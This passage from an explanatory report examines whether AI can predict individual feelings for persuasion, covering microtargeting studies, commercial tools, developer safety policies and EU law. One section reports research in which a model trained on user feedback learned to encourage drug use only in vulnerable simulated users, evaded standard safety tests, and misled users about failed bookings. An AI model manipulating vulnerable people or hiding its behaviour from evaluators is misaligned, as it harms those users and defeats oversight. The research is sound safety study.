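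The results don't contradict those of Coppock and colleagues. Americans already had firm views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, while many had probably thought little about a particular immigration bill. The program also relied on a group difference that any campaign could find by testing its messages, so its success doesn't show that predicting individual feelings would help.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) found a larger effect for one group. In an online experiment during the 2020 election, a program chose which of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden each person saw. Among people who had no party and had not yet voted, its choices raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points more than random choices did. It had no significant average effect on people who supported a party. If the five advertisements were equally effective on average, a gain of 8.7 points would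 require σ to be at least 7.5. But part of the gain over random choice could come from avoiding advertisements that worked badly for everyone, and an effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance.

Testing messages on a crowd often seems more useful than predicting individuals' reactions. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) reports that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal, while theories about which messages suit which subgroups gave mixed results. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people. It found small but meaningful differences between the advertisements, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which ones would work.

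By the formula, the best of five advertisements will be 2.3 points better than a typical one if their average effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, as Coppock and colleagues estimated for vote intention. A campaign that tested its advertisements accurately could gain all of this without any personal data. It would need a perfect model to gain as much from individual prediction with a σ of 2.

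### Small gains across millions of people

How accurate a prediction must be also depends on how many people the persuader can reach. A gain of 0.14 percentage points in support is far too small to detect in most experiments, but among 10 million voters it means 14,000 more supporters. That could decide a close election, and a company selling a profitable product may also find a gain of that size worthwhile.

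The calculation works only if the gain is an increase in the share of people who change sides. An average shift of half a point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone feels slightly warmer toward a policy but nobody votes differently.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. Its simulation counted people as persuaded if their rating was above the middle of the 5-point scale, and estimated that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That estimate depends heavily on the cutoff, because someone whose rating moves from 2.9 to 3.1 counts as newly persuaded even though they have barely changed their view of the advertisement and may not have changed their view of the policy at all.

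Small effects also don't necessarily add up when people see many messages. If each advertisement had the same effect as the one before, a campaign that showed people hundreds of them could have a large influence. Coppock and colleagues couldn't test this directly, but they found that one more advertisement worked about as well in closely contested states, where people see far more of them, as it did elsewhere. That is weak evidence that repeated exposure doesn't quickly weaken the effect. The best evidence against adding up small gains comes from a more recent field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), which found that prolonged covert persuasion changed people's politics very little.

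### Learning from replies instead of predicting them

A persuader who can see how people respond may not need to predict anything in advance. Suppose a fraudster knows nothing about a man and sends him five differently worded demands, one a week. If the man answers only the one that threatens to tell his employer, the fraudster has learned which kind of pressure works on him. In the formula, ρ was zero for the first message but is well above zero for the sixth.

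In a conversation, a persuader can learn within minutes what concerns a person. A woman who is reluctant to switch energy suppliers may say that she worries about being cut off during the change. A chatbot can then address that worry, even if a model with her full profile would not have predicted it. A model that scores low on a benchmark without conversations may therefore still be persuasive when it talks with someone.

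How useful the replies are depends on what they reveal. Friendly replies may show only that someone is enjoying the conversation, which is why Wei and colleagues treat how persuasive people find a chatbot and how much their opinions change as separate outcomes. David Rand, who worked on the study by Tappin and colleagues, told MIT News that a company selling products on Facebook can see who buys them and keep adjusting its targeting, while political campaigns rarely get reliable information on how people voted. Trial and error should therefore help sellers and fraudsters more than campaigns.

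### Finding a few vulnerable people

The formula gives an average gain across everyone, but some persuaders need to find only a few people. Suppose 2% of people are vulnerable to a scam. A model correctly flags 80% of them, and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not vulnerable | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
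| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The model looks poor by ordinary measures. Only 160 of the 1,140 people it flags (14%) are vulnerable. Its accuracy is 89.8%, while a program that never flagged anybody would be right 98% of the time. Its Matthews correlation is 0.31, close to the 0.29 that GPT-5.2 scored for likes and dislikes in Serbia.

Yet the model could make the scam profitable. Suppose each contact costs the fraudster $1 and each vulnerable person contacted brings in $10. Contacting all 10,000 people would cost $10,000 and bring in $2,000. Contacting only the 1,140 flagged people would cost $1,140 and bring in $1,600. Each false alarm costs the fraudster only $1, as long as the person ignores the message and doesn't report it.

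The same list could help a bank decide whose unusual payments to check before they go through. The bank would have to consider that it would needlessly delay 980 customers and miss 40 vulnerable ones.

Rare vulnerability is also easy to overlook in persuasion experiments. If a message moves 2% of people by 20 points and has no effect on anyone else, its average effect is 0.4 points. The standard deviation of its effects is 2.8 points, not far from the illustrative σ of 2. A modest σ can therefore result from slight differences among everyone or from a few extremely susceptible people. The formula assumes a bell curve, so it describes only the first case.

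*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticizes research on digital platforms for focusing on average effects and neglecting the groups that advertisers target. For the study, more than 10,000 Americans installed an app that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Those who saw Facebook advertisements discouraging people from voting were 1.9% less likely to vote, according to On Wisconsin, the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine. However, advertisers chose who saw these messages and may have picked people who were already less likely to vote.

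### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A model can also learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that far stronger ones have since replaced. They trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like those a chatbot company might collect, but another language model played the users and gave the ratings.

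In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers then adjusted it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The model gave safe advice at first, but when every user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage users to act on the urge.

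The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward encouragement of harmful behavior. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written background details suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It learned to use other differences between the two groups, so it didn't need an explicit description of gullibility.

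In this experiment, the model only had to learn which replies earned approval from which kinds of people. It never produced a prediction of anyone's feelings that researchers could have scored. Ordinary safety tests also didn't detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. A test that averages over typical users would have a similar problem, because if a model always harmed the vulnerable 2% and never harmed anyone else, 98% of its conversations would look fine.

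Two attempts to prevent the behavior worked only partly. Adding safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. In a setting where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that they had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

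The results show that this kind of training can reward manipulation, but not how often it leads to manipulation in real products. No real person took part, and the users' backgrounds probably contained clearer clues to their vulnerability than most people give a chatbot. The researchers found similar harmful behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

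Later studies have tested parts of this process separately. Hackenburg and colleagues used a personalized reward model, and Ψ-Bench used a profile-guessing model. Neither team looked for a small group of highly susceptible people. Researchers could do that with real participants by choosing a harmless outcome, such as accepting a poor deal in a low-stakes game, and checking whether a model trained on feedback concentrates its pressure on the people most likely to give in.

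## Products, company policies and laws that bear on the capability

Companies sell tools that are supposed to predict how people will feel or behave, but they advertise accuracy figures without the baselines needed to judge them. AI developers and the European Union have rules on manipulation, which cover some uses of these predictions.

### A personality model with a 90% accuracy claim

On November 12, 2026, the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Customers supply material such as interview transcripts or emails. The system then assesses the person on 50 traits, including motivation and response to stress, and simulates how they might act in different situations. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), the company reports 90% predictive accuracy. The company says its research involved more than 7,000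 participants and that it checked the system's outputs against established psychological assessments and what participants later did.

The claim doesn't define a correct prediction or give a baseline. A score of 90% would be unimpressive if nearly everyone behaved the same way, but extraordinary on an evenly balanced question. Suppose a program has to say whether each person is above or below the median on some trait. If its predictions correlate with people's scores at r, and both follow bell curves, its expected accuracy is:

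accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Source of the prediction | r | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of different kinds of words a person uses | 0.22 | 57% |
| Facebook likes | 0.56 | 69% |
| The same questionnaire taken earlier (illustrative) | 0.80 | 80% |
| Needed for 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

The first row comes from a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people, cited by MoveTheNeedle.news, in which word counts explained about 5% of the variation in Big Five scores (a correlation of √0.05 ≈ 0.22). Modern language models use much more than word counts, so they could exceed 57%. But to reach 90% on a balanced question, Thorsten-4 would have to predict people's scores better than their own earlier answers usually do.

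Even a well-supported 90% figure for traits or behavior would be little help in judging how someone will feel when they read a message. An earlier millionways product dealt more directly with emotion. AlleyWatch describes it as spotting signs of anxiety and mood swings in patients from their text or voice.

### An advertising tool that predicts an audience's response

In summer 2026, the London advertising research company System1 launched a tool that screens up to 100 video advertisements at a time and rates each one's likely effect as low, medium or high. MediaPost's *AI Tool Uses Human Emotion To Predict Ad Outcomes* reports that System1 trained the tool on 18 million emotional responses from people, and that the tool's results matched the human response nine times out of ten in early tests.

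This figure also lacks a baseline, such as the score for always answering "medium". The tool withholds a result when its confidence is low. If it withheld 20 advertisements out of 100 and rated 72 of the other 80 correctly, it would be right for 90% of the results it showed but only 72% of the advertisements it received.

The tool is also designed to predict an audience's response. PPC Land's *System1 adds AI layer to Test Your Ad as creative measurement race* (2026) describes the underlying database of more than 100,000 advertisements and a sample report based on 150 viewers. Averaging over 150 people hides most of the differences between them, so a program could predict the average very well without knowing anything about a particular viewer. According to Research Live's *Daivid launches gen AI ad analysis tool*, the rival company Daivid trained its models partly on facial expressions,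 which also predict average reactions better than individual ones.

### How AI developers treat manipulation

Google DeepMind has the most detailed policy of the three largest American developers. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the framework's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, April 2026) still lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

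For each risk, DeepMind defines a critical capability level, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. It tests new frontier models before their first public release and sets an alert threshold that a model is meant to cross before reaching the critical level. When a model crosses the threshold, the company analyzes the risk more closely and plans a response. It can still release a model that has reached the critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Among other things, it considers whether other companies' models are equally capable and poorly safeguarded, because one more such model would then add little risk. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework introduced lower levels for significant but less severe risks, though none for manipulation.

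*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the nine studies behind this policy, which involved more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers first recorded each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned participants to no AI, a model explicitly told to manipulate them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards, they measured attitudes again and observed behavior, such as how people invested in a simulation or which dietary supplements they preferred. They also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts.

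The models used the most manipulative tactics when told to manipulate. They were least effective on health topics, and success on one topic did not predict success on another. DeepMind has since run these evaluations on its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 4.

King defines harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities. The studies she describes measured whether people changed and what tactics were used, but did not test whether a model could identify a particular person's vulnerability. A model that influenced everyone slightly with the same argument could score as well as one that found each person's vulnerability.

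In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which listed persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities to track. OpenAI removed persuasion in the April 2025 version and limited tracking to capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that met several other conditions. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

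In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered persuasion too poorly understood to include in its commitments. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

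OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from tracking a person's emotional state without consent. Both rules apply to more than bodily signals. None of the three companies has set a threshold for how accurately a model may predict an individual's feelings. Their published tests in this area measure persuasion.

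### The harm that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. The first ban covers systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

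The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. A fraudster who uses AI to send a man a frightening fake demand for payment would probably break the first ban if the man stood to lose a large sum. The case is harder for an advertiser who offers the same man a loan by promising relief from his shame, because the Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. The loan advertisement might still be illegal if it deceived him about ruinous terms or singled him out because he was poor. A debt counselor's gentler letter would be legal, since it neither deceives nor harms him.

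Shame and gullibility are not on the Act's list of vulnerabilities. A chatbot that learned to single out gullible users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, might therefore fall outside the second ban. Encouraging those users to take drugs could still violate the first. The bans are also hard to apply to a campaign that shifts millions of people's opinions by a fraction of a point, because it may be impossible to show that it significantly harmed anyone.

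### Feelings inferred from text and from heart rate

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as a face or voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education therefore does not cover inferring emotions from text alone, as MoveTheNeedle.news notes. Heart rate is a physiological characteristic, so a chatbot that infers feelings from it almost certainly falls under the emotion recognition rules.

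| EU rule | Chatbot using text | Chatbot using heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation (since February 2025) | Apply | Apply |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education (since February 2025) | Does not apply | Applies, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition (since August 2026) | Does not apply | Applies |
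| High-risk requirements (from December 2, 2027) | Apply only for listed purposes, such as hiring | Apply |
| Data protection law (since May 2018) | Applies | Applies, often with stricter conditions for health data |

A company would break the duty to inform its customers if it secretly gave a chatbot their heart rates, as Wei and colleagues did with participants in an experiment. Secretly inferring customers' feelings from their messages would not break that particular duty.

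This difference is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. A pulse can show that someone is agitated, but a sentence such as "I can't face opening this letter" also reveals what the person is afraid of. Collecting bodily signals is more intrusive in one respect, though, because people have less control over their heartbeat than over their words.

Whether a product counts as emotion recognition under EU law can depend on which data it analyzes. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a patented system that transcribes speech and analyzes its tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Using the voice analysis to infer emotion would count as emotion recognition, while analyzing only the transcript would not. A recruiter in the EU is not allowed to infer emotion from the sound of a candidate's voice but may run the transcript through a system such as Thorsten-4. From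 December 2027, hiring systems that profile candidates will have to meet the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight. The recruiter will have to understand what evidence produced a score and be able to disregard it.

### Rules for the models underneath

Many products rely on general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, whose developers have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign.

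For their most capable models, signatories agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. OpenAI has therefore committed to assessing manipulation by the models it offers in the EU, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Because the code mentions personalized targeting, it comes closer to covering individual prediction than the developers' own thresholds do, but it doesn't prescribe a test of how well a model predicts one person's reactions. Fraud against vulnerable people would also fit the code's definition poorly unless it were carried out on a large scale.

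### Data protection and profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fills part of the gap for text. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences, health or behavior. Predicting that a particular customer will feel ashamed of a bill is profiling under this definition, whether the prediction is based on their emails or their pulse. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell the customer what it uses the data for and let them see the data it holds about them.

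Under EU law, people can always stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. With some exceptions, they also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusal of a loan. Stricter conditions apply to data that reveal someone's health, so inferring depression from chat messages is riskier for a company than inferring annoyance. Since October 2025, political advertisers have needed explicit consent to use people's personal data to target them online.

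These rights are of little use to people who don't know they are being profiled. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of a customer who lets a company record a call for quality assurance and has little reason to expect the company to infer their motives. It raises similar questions about the research behind Thorsten-4, in which the youngest interviewee was eight.

### Restricting the prediction or its use

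Supporters of stricter limits can argue that existing rules often apply too late. A fraudster can profit from predictions that are usually wrong, and victims may never learn why they received a particular message. Developers test how much their models persuade people on average, which can hide severe effects on a few people. Text is far easier to collect than heart rates, yet the emotion recognition rules don't cover text. Limiting what a model can infer would protect people even when nobody discovers the misuse.

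But limiting the inference itself would also block helpful uses. A chatbot has to infer feelings from text to notice that someone is grieving or in danger, and an app for smokers needs their past reactions to choose suitable messages. Northeastern University's *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (2026) describes early research on forecasting people's emotions about a day in advance. Models built for each individual were more accurate than the average response across all participants. That baseline is easy to beat, since the simplest individual model used only the person's own average, which can't warn of an unusually bad day. Still, a tool that could give such a warning would need the capability that a strict limit would remove.

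A limit on individual prediction might also do little to reduce persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Much of this cost advantage would probably remain without individual prediction, because personal information has added little to AI persuasion in large experiments. Fraudsters could also avoid a developer's restrictions by using open-weight models.

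The evidence so far favors restricting harmful and secret uses over trying to remove the capability. For example, the EU could extend its rule on informing people to cover companies that infer feelings from text to choose sales or political messages, while exempting medical and safety uses. Fraudsters would ignore the rule, so it would mainly restrain legitimate businesses. Stronger limits would be easier to justify if tests showed that models could reliably identify vulnerable people from a few ordinary messages.
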